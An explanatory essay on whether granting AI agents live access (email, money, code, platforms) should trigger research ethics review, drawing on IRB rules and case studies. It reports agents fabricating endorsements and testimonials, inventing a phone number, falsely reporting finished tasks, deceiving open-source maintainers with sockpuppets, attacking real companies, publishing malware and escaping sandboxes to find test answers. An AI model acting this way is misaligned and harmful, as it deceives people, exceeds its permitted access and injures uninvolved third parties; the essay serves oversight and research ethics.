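# Should Giving AI Agents Real-World Access Trigger Ethics Review of an Experiment?

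## What an affordance is and how research review is triggered

On 25 December 2025, a group of AI agents with the goal "do random acts of kindness" sent an unsolicited email to the programmer Rob Pike. The developer Simon Willison traced it to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, conceded that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but, Gizmodo reported, defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

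An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through software tools to pursue a goal that a person has set. Researchers increasingly run experiments that give agents real accounts, real money and access to the open internet. When such an experiment goes wrong, it mostly harms third parties, meaning people and organisations that never agreed to take part. Universities and funders already use research ethics review to check studies on people before they begin, but many agent experiments fall outside it. An access trigger would bring them in by requiring researchers to seek review before starting any experiment that gives an agent live access, which is the ability to act on real systems or people.

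### Affordances, capabilities and permissions

An affordance, or "access" in everyday language, is something that an agent's setup lets it do in the world, such as send email, make payments, publish or run code. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues describe affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They separate affordances from capabilities, which belong to the system itself. For example, a model can be capable of writing a persuasive letter without being connected to a mail server, but the connection is what lets it send the letter to a stranger.

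Sharkey and colleagues also sort capabilities by how close they are to use. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do with any imaginable set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities lie between the two and include whatever the system could do with further affordances it can obtain from its present position. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find an online calculator. Arithmetic is harmless, but an agent with a browser and an email address could similarly open accounts on other websites. A researcher who lists only the tools the agent has at the start may miss much of what it can end up doing.

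A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can technically open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. An agent may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site. Operators can restrict posting with a read-only credential, which removes the affordance, or with a prompt that forbids it, which leaves the affordance in place and relies on the model to comply. Only the credential protects outsiders when the model misreads or disregards its instructions.

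Four kinds of affordance are at issue in agent experiments. Each has a live form and a simulated one.

| Affordance | Live form | Simulated form |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | A browser on the open web | Saved copies of websites on a local server |
| Payment | A bank card or a funded account | A ledger of play money |
| Code execution | A command line on a machine with a network connection | A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems |
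| Contact with strangers | A working email, telephone or social media account | A mock inbox in which scripts or other models write the replies |

These affordances overlap a good deal. An agent with a browser can write to a stranger through a contact form, without an email account. Code that can open network connections can do most of what a browser does. Stix and colleagues add that an agent with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, which weakens supervision of everything else in the setup. They advise asking whether the task needs each affordance, then considering every action it would make possible and limiting it accordingly.

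### How an institutional review board works

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on people. Elsewhere, they are usually called research ethics committees. IRBs operate under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a federal regulation that dates from 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), 15 departments and agencies adopted the rule alongside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and they revised it substantially in 2017.

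HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review. The board may call in outside specialists, who advise but do not vote. A board without a computer scientist would probably need one of these specialists to understand an agent's setup.

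Review starts when the investigator submits a protocol, the written plan of the study, to the board. The Common Rule imposes further requirements only if the project is research and involves a human subject. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Broadly, a project involves a human subject if the investigator interacts with a living person or uses private information about one.

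Some studies that involve human subjects are exempt. The rule lists eight exempt categories, including surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour under certain conditions, and brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree beforehand. If such an intervention involves deception, it is exempt only if the subject has agreed in advance to be misled. A stranger who answers an agent's email has not agreed to take part or to be misled. A few exempt categories still require a limited review, mainly of privacy safeguards.

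Expedited review is available for minimal-risk research of the kinds on a list that HHS publishes, and for minor changes to approved studies. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The board's chair or one or more experienced members handle the review. They can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. Remaining studies go to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of members, including a non-scientist, must be present. Approval requires a majority of those present.

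A board can approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or reject it with written reasons. It normally requires the informed consent of every subject. To waive consent, it must find, among other things, that the risk is minimal, that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. It can send an observer to watch the research, and it can suspend a study that departs from its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. Investigators must report changes to the board and get approval before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. Giving an agent a payment card in the middle of an approved study would be such a change, so boards already have a way to deal with affordances added during a project.

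The procedure gives much less consideration to people outside the study. To approve a study, the board must find that risks to subjects are minimised and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Harm to anyone else comes up in the reporting duties, which require institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". A board that follows the text closely could therefore learn that a bystander was harmed without ever having had to weigh that risk beforehand.

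The Common Rule applies to institutions mainly through federal funding. It covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that does non-exempt human-subjects research with HHS support must file a Federalwide Assurance, a written commitment to follow the rule, with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). OHRP projects about 13,000 filings a year, according to *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)* by the ethics training provider CITI Program. HHS generally counts an institution as engaged in non-exempt human-subjects research when its employees or agents obtain data for research by interacting with living people. "Agents" here means people who act for the institution, including students, not software.

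Until 2026 the form also let a US institution tick a box to extend the Common Rule to all its non-exempt research on human subjects, whoever paid for it. OHRP gave notice in the *Federal Register* (2025) that it planned to remove the box, and it updated the form in March 2026. Universities may keep the wider commitment as internal policy, but OHRP no longer oversees the research it covers. CITI Program notes that some states, including Virginia, had tied their own protections to the box. If a company or non-profit pays for its own agent experiment, nobody outside the project has to review the plan in advance unless another law applies or the organization chooses to go to a board.

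### What can trigger a review

A review trigger is a fact about a project that obliges its authors to get it reviewed before it starts. The Common Rule requires two such facts together, a human subject in the study and federal support or regulation. A project that lacks either one falls outside the federal requirement. An agent experiment can easily lack both, since its authors may regard the software as the only thing under study and may have private funding. Even in ordinary research these facts can be hard to establish. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) lists "When is IRB approval required?" as a common question in the emails the office received between 2020 and 2024.

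AI developers have adopted triggers that depend on what a model can do. Stix and colleagues cite two from 2025. Anthropic set its threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind set its threshold at the point where use of a system has substantially accelerated AI development. These thresholds govern the developer's own safety measures and do not send outside researchers' experiments to a committee. Stix and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet set them precisely, because experts disagree about which capabilities matter for loss of control, what they consist of and at what level they become dangerous.

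An access trigger would depend on what the researchers have connected the model to, which can vary independently of how capable the model is. A mediocre model with a mailing list can pester thousands of people, while a far better one in a properly sealed sandbox cannot write to anybody. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions and hold that the need for auditing rises with either. One of their main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand an AI system's affordances, which makes their paper a close forerunner of the access trigger. However, they were concerned with catastrophic risk from the most advanced systems and with the companies that train and release them. They also put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility, which a rule for a university group with a commercial model and a mailbox could hardly do.

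One of their arguments does apply to experiments. Earlier auditing frameworks distinguished mainly between training a system and deploying it. Sharkey and colleagues consider this distinction an imperfect proxy for affordances, since a system can have dangerous ones while still in training. The distinction between experimenting with an agent and deploying it is similarly imperfect, because an agent in an experiment may have every affordance of a released product.

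Access also has a practical advantage as a trigger because researchers can establish it before they begin. They know whether they have given an agent a payment card, but they may not know whether it will involve a human subject until it has picked someone to write to. Reachable capabilities make the trigger harder to define, because an agent can obtain affordances by itself, such as an account it opens through a browser. Any rule would have to cover these as well as the affordances researchers provide.

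An access trigger for federally supported research might not need a new regulation. The Common Rule already lets department and agency heads require classes of research that their agencies support, but that the rule does not otherwise cover, to meet some or all of its requirements. An agency that funds computer science could in principle apply that clause to experiments that give AI agents live access. The clause would not cover privately funded experiments.

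### The Belmont and Menlo principles

The ethical reasoning behind the Common Rule comes from three principles in the Belmont Report, which a US national commission on research with human subjects issued on 18 April 1979. Respect for persons means treating people as autonomous, so that they take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and protecting people with diminished autonomy. Beneficence means avoiding harm and systematically weighing risks against benefits. Justice means selecting subjects fairly and distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. When federal officials decide whether the Common Rule covers an activity, the law still requires their decision to be consistent with these principles.

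The Belmont Report was written for biomedical and behavioural research, and computer scientists found it difficult to apply. Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Four principles*, explains that ethical failures among computer security researchers led the US Department of Homeland Security to commission a framework for research on information and communication technology. That framework, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), came out of sixteen months of workshops and meetings.

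The Menlo Report kept the three Belmont principles and widened them. Respect for persons now extends to people who are affected by the research but are not its targets. Beneficence calls for assessing the risk to every stakeholder, including network operators and ordinary users. Under justice, the Menlo Report warns against choosing a population merely because it is convenient.

Their fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, has two parts. Compliance means finding out which laws, contracts and terms of use apply to a study and designing the study to respect them. Transparency and accountability mean explaining the study's purposes, methods and risks openly and answering for the consequences. Dittrich and colleagues thought this deserved its own principle partly because network researchers often cannot identify everyone with a stake in their work. Salganik's rough test, in the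 section *Respect for Law and Public Interest*, is whether the researcher would be comfortable seeing the procedures described on the front page of a home-town newspaper.

In *The Menlo Report*, Dittrich and colleagues also propose that reviewers start by asking whether an activity has "human-harming potential". The older practice was to ask only whether it involved human subjects. They argue that communication technology distances researchers from the people they affect and lets a single study affect very large numbers of people quickly. One of their cases is close to that of an agent in a sandbox. A researcher runs live malicious software on a private platform to watch its exchanges with the criminals who control it, and the software might still infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection. They would have the board weigh that possibility against the hazards users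 already face online and the value of the knowledge, and have researchers prepare for accidents, for instance with a list of parties to notify.

None of this has legal force. Dittrich and colleagues recommended no enforcement mechanism, and they observed that computer researchers often never dealt with an IRB, either because they did not know of the requirement or because they believed their work did not involve human subjects. The boards had limited technical expertise and could mistake a risky study for an exempt one. An access trigger would reach the researchers who never apply, but boards would still need reviewers who understand the projects.

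## Field experiments that gave agents email accounts, money and public platforms

AI Village, the project behind the email to Rob Pike, has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. The organisers' published accounts describe no ethics review. They set the agents' limits themselves, and added several only after something had gone wrong.

### Email to charities, journalists and programmers

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, a set of questions and answers from June 2026, each agent that joins gets a Linux computer with an internet connection, a Google Workspace account that includes email, and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. It can install any program on the computer. Some agents have used their Google accounts to sign up for Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful. Sharkey and colleagues would count what an agent can do with these extra accounts among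 its reachable capabilities.

The organisers of the AI Village post a goal in a group chat and mostly leave the agents to work on it alone. Between April and December 2025 they set 16 goals for 19 models, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to a San Francisco park for an event and made about $200 selling merchandise.

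One goal in AI Village was for the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They recruited 39 participants for a survey about trust in AI recommendations but forgot to include the experimental condition. AI Village's *Research Robots* (October 2025) reports that the organisers intervened during planning because the agents' first design would have promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that did not exist. GPT-5 separately drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it. Sage's staff did the work of a review board, and were able to do it in time because they saw the plans before any participant did.

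Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks in the autumn of 2025. The organizers did not catch these emails beforehand. Most contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

The agents sent some of the emails to persuade charities to adopt a benefits eligibility checker, which they had built toward a goal of reducing global poverty. They sent the others to promote a daily puzzle game, their second goal. According to a running summary on the site of AI Digest, the research initiative that hosts the Village, the agents sent more than 120 emails about the game, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary and the site carried a warning about possible inaccuracies.

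Heifer International was the only charity to reply about the benefits tool, and two of its representatives separately declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also validated the tool. The claim grew in later emails until one agent was telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. An agent also told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when another agent had done so. In the puzzle campaign, the agents invented teacher testimonials and player counts. Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first but began making things up after five to ten.

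The agents emailed other organisations using Heifer's name to vouch for a tool it had turned down. Each recipient could delete the message, but Heifer could not protect its reputation that way. The Common Rule protects living people, so damage to a charity's reputation would not count under it even if the rule covered the Village. A review that started with what the agents could do, and to whom, would have had more reason to consider that damage.

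Tekofsky's post, published on 21 November, discussed the emails mainly as evidence on whether models lie. Willison thought this missed the point. He expected agents to make mistakes, and he objected to letting them send real people unsolicited email that no human had checked. Five weeks after the post, the organisers set the "random acts of kindness" goal without having told the agents not to write to strangers.

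The agent that wrote to Pike found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Pike was the third recipient that day, after the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Another agent thanked the staff of The Carpentries, an educational non-profit. The email to Pike ended with a notice that it came from an AI system and that conversations with the system were published online by default, which would have included any complaint sent in reply. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry.

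Binksmith replied to Willison that the organisers give agents email accounts to see how well they handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event. He said that until recently the agents had not emailed many people, and he thought the wasted time was minimal. However, he accepted that the organisers should probably have acted earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty, and that people had reacted more negatively than the team had predicted. The organisers changed the prompt to forbid unsolicited email.

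Willison at first thought they should have disabled the email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could register for free webmail elsewhere. Removing an agent's access to a tool therefore protects outsiders only if the agent cannot regain that access by itself.

Binksmith explains that by June 2026 the organisers had gone further and required agents to submit the recipient and text through an approval tool before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. The organisers approve a request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. They adopted this test because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

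This is a form of ethics review, applied to single messages. It can stop a bad email that a committee reading the plan would never have foreseen. But the reviewers also run the experiment and want it to be worth watching, and an IRB member with that conflict of interest would be barred from taking part in the review. The tool also works only if the agent uses it, because the instruction to do so is still only part of the prompt.

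The agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village. The second exemption lets them affect the people who run websites for agents without approval. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers, and posted 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) tells this as a joke about how much Opus writes, but whoever pays for ClawPrint's servers may object to the volume.

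The agents' access changed much less during 2025 than the models did. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 emailed potential participants for the survey that summer, it made up most of the addresses. AI Village's organisers wrote in 2026 that agents became skilled enough to reach people by themselves only in the autumn of 2025. A board reviewing the project in April would have assessed agents that could hardly find a stranger's email address. Sage adds each leading new model as it appears, so an access trigger that applied only once, when the organisers opened the accounts, would have missed this improvement. Newer models can also be more cautious. The organisers report that their GPT-5.6 agents write themselves rules on outreach that are stricter than the prompt.

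A recipient may not know whom to hold responsible for an agent's email. The email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in the experiment. The Village's emails did link to the project, however. In February 2026 an AI agent also wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Email from an agent may come from a study, a product or somebody's hobby, and a recipient can rarely tell which unless the message names an operator.

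### One app in Apple's review queue

An agent can also take up the time of people who work for a platform. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX, a project that runs open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a long, real-world task and study its work mainly by reading its logs. In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

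The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. They gave it an Apple Developer account, a Gmail account for writing to Apple, a GitHub account and administrator rights on a virtual machine. They kept that machine isolated, checked on the agent daily and relied on Apple's requirement that a human release the finished app. Their list of guardrails does not include an ethics board.

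Kapoor and colleagues first did two dry runs, stopping both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue. In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Humans intervened five times, but the team attributed only one of these interventions to the agent, which had lost track of where the team had stored its credentials.

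The team also found in the logs, after missing it during the run, that the agent had made up a telephone number. Apple's form required one, and the agent entered a plausible number from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. The team had told the agent that it would lose marks for avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to make up the number. If the number had not come from the reserved range, Apple's reviewers might have called a stranger. The reviewers also approved the app with a sound switch that does nothing and screenshots with visible formatting errors.

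Kapoor and colleagues sent their results to Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing, much as security researchers warn a company about a flaw before announcing it. They worried that others could flood the App Store with automated submissions, since setting up the agent had taken only about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees. The notice gave Apple time to prepare, but it could not serve as consent, because Apple's reviewers had already handled the app.

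The team ends with six recommendations for similar experiments: state which capability the test measures, record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent in real time, do dry runs and report the cost. These are mostly meant to make results easier to interpret, and none is for ethics review. Real-time monitoring would help outsiders most. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using a second agent to flag anomalies, citing the Village's emails and the invented phone number in their own experiment. Such a monitor could have stopped later false emails, though perhaps not the first. The Village's approval tool can stop even the first if the agent submits the email for approval.

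Publishing an experiment's logs lets outsiders check it, but can also expose details of people who never joined it. Willison found Pike's email address in transcripts that the Village's website sent to any visitor's browser, and he redacted it before quoting them. The organisers now offer more than a year of transcripts to researchers.

### Shops with an agent in charge

In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs started with a much safer public by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic says the job was to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The goods, money and customers were real. The Decoder reported that the agent could research products on the web but that its email tool was simulated. A single experiment can therefore give an agent some kinds of real-world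 access and simulate others.

The shop lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In a second phase, the companies gave the agent an AI manager called Seymour Cash, after which discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Kapoor and colleagues report that this version made a weekly profit. In both phases, most of the people who exploited the agent worked for the company that had installed it, so the experiment's sponsors bore most of its costs.

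Andon Labs then opened a shop, Andon Market, to the public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also mixed up employees' schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as part store and part social experiment.

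Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so their wages do not depend on how well the agent runs the business. Their employment contracts probably protect them better than a consent form would, but do nothing for applicants who spent time being interviewed by software and did not get the job. Fortune also describes a café where the lead agent screened CVs, interviewed candidates for a barista job by telephone and made the offers. Hiring is easy to overlook when listing what an agent can do at the start of a project, but it becomes possible once the agent has money and a way to contact people.

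### Invited participants on a private server

Another team recruited the people its agents might harm. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran in OpenClaw on isolated virtual machines. Each had an email account, access to a private Discord chat server and unrestricted use of a command line, and some had administrator rights. The team deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent.

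Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher approved a more drastic option, it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail.

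These agents had much the same access as those in the Village, namely email, a computer and an internet connection. The main difference was that the participants were volunteers who knew they were dealing with AI agents and had come to attack them, and the agents' owners were part of the project. A rule that required review based only on agents' access would send both projects to a committee, but a sensible committee would spend much less time on this one.

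Even so, the private server did not contain the agents, because their email could reach anybody. In the opening exercise, the team gave them the names of lab members and told them to find each person and email them a greeting. When an agent failed to find the right address, someone corrected it over Discord, and this supervision kept the exercise within the lab.

### What live access adds to a simulation

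Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluation because benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software can grade automatically, have several weaknesses. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability, since developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade and test questions leak into training data. It can also understate the ability of a model that fails for an irrelevant reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. And benchmarks usually measure average performance over many cheap attempts, while a regulator who wants early warning needs to know the best an agent can do with enough money and a little help. The app run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied. Repeating it hundreds of times would be too expensive, but one run was enough to warn app stores about what agents may soon do.

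They concede that one run cannot rank models, that others cannot reproduce it exactly and that most published accounts come only from the experimenters. Tekofsky calls events in the Village existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often. Each model in the Village has one running copy with one memory, so an odd habit may come from the model or only from that copy's history.

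Some of the findings did require real-world access. A copy of Apple's form on a local server would probably have exposed the invented phone number, but it could not have shown whether Apple would approve the app anyway. In the Village's second fundraiser, in 2026, much more capable agents raised only $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky attributes this mainly to the public's waning interest, though the organisers had also closed the group chat in which people used to help the agents. A simulation could not have measured the public's interest, because its designers would have decided how interested the donors were. Simulated recipients of the Christmas emails would likewise have reflected the organisers' expectations, which turned out to be too optimistic.

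The organisers could have studied the false claims in the 300 emails by sending all outgoing mail to a folder that nobody else could open, which would have given them much the same texts. Heifer's refusal set off the first round of exaggeration, but a scripted refusal could have done the same, and in the puzzle campaign the agents needed no reply at all. The organisers therefore learned very little by taking up the recipients' time. Before an experiment starts, a reviewer could ask which results depend on a stranger's response and which depend only on what the agent tries to send.

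Volunteers can fill part of the gap left by scripted users. In *Agents of Chaos* and in Anthropic's office, real people were inventive and mischievous in ways that scripted users are not. But a researcher trying to break an agent will not react as Pike did on Christmas Day, and the volunteers could reveal little about how uninvolved people feel when software writes to them.

Long, realistic tasks do not always require live access. Kapoor and colleagues count two sandboxed projects among open-world evaluations, one in which Claude played a Pokémon game and one in which a team of Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A review trigger based on real-world access would not cover either. However, Kapoor and colleagues expect realistic sandboxes to become harder to build as agents learn to look up answers online and exploit bugs in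 the tests. At some point the real environment may be both cheaper and more informative, and they cite the progression from simulated shops to Anthropic's real one as an example. Researchers would then save the expense of building a sandbox, but reviewers, charities and strangers with public email addresses would do some of the work unpaid.

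## Safety tests in which agents acted on real people and systems

The agents in AI Village annoyed strangers while trying to be kind to them. In the summer of 2026, testers found that agents taking cybersecurity tests had broken into real companies' systems, and that one had tried to trick real programmers into accepting malicious code. The agents were supposed to break into simulated systems, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported one of these cases, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI reported others.

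AISI connected its agents to the internet deliberately. Anthropic and a contractor connected theirs by accident, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline. An access trigger depends on researchers knowing what access they are granting. It would have applied to AISI's test from the start, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have told a review board, in good faith, that their agents had no live access.

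### Access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a routine test. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network built to resemble a real one) with an existing one. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. A sandbox kept each agent away from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out, but no similar safeguard protected people on the internet.

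Agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs (8 percent). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

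These rates are a poor guide to how each model would behave elsewhere, because some runs influenced others. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also opened accounts with outside providers and put a server containing attack code on the public internet, though OpenAI knows of no real system that contacted the server. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

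That agent was active for about a day and a half, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduced. It searched GitHub for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, researched the maintainers and emailed them under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent swapped in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed a mistake. A maintainer recognized the deception and refused the code.

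AISI found no real-world harm, but it apparently did not count the maintainers' time or the experience of being lied to by a stranger. It acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. For instance, the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious member of the public had run the code. AISI also concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and the people who were vigilant had not agreed to take part in a test.

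AISI names several causes. The agents pursued their goal persistently and explored routes nobody had intended. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going out of scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed telling. (AISI (2026) later defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits.) OpenAI notes that the prompt did list the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The prompt did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

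Another cause was that AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, it says, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AI Village's organisers had a similar problem when their agents learned to find strangers' addresses. AISI's lapse is more worrying, because assessing what new models can do is the institute's job. A review board that approved internet access once for a whole series of tests could easily have made the same mistake.

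AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the out-of-scope actions began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Before publishing its report a week later, AISI told GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had dealt with, and AISI contacted other affected parties. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to prepare for this kind of notification before they start.

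### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet found three incidents, involving six runs. In August the company discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

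Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, therefore reports a total of four incidents, seven runs and four models.

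The first count is about one run in 23,500, against one in 12 at AISI. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude might have got online, whereas AISI's covers one hard exercise with the internet open throughout.

All four incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and none of the prompts limited where it could look. Anthropic describes the effects as follows.

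| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
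| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Stopped once it realised the target was real |

Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had not identified the company when it published the package. Giving an agent the ability to publish can therefore affect systems that nobody could predict from a list of its intended targets.

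Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target in the test shared its name with a working website. Similarly, in a test run by Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July and identified no impact beyond the site's own data. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error also gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

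The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats Anthropic's four cases as a fault in the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures. That reading matters for review because one supplier's mistake can enter several laboratories' experiments at once. A committee reading each laboratory's plan would find the same assurance that the environment was offline. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. A reviewer could ask for the results of that check without knowing much about cybersecurity, and this would help more than asking only whether the researchers intend to grant access.

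The prompt's false statement may also have done harm. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently with real systems if the prompt had said that internet access was available. Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated removes one of its reasons to be careful, and researchers cannot always be sure that the statement is true.

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and tried to notify the organisations on 27 July. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The fourth incident went unnoticed from January to August. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected. Under an access trigger, a review board would not have seen these projects beforehand, and without a search of old transcripts the companies might never have learned what had happened.

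### Access the agents obtained themselves

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They had no direct internet connection but could install software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already got online through a vulnerability in that service by 26 May 2026, and on 8 July agents began another escape through a different, previously unknown vulnerability. They then found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models and datasets, had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run the platform to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

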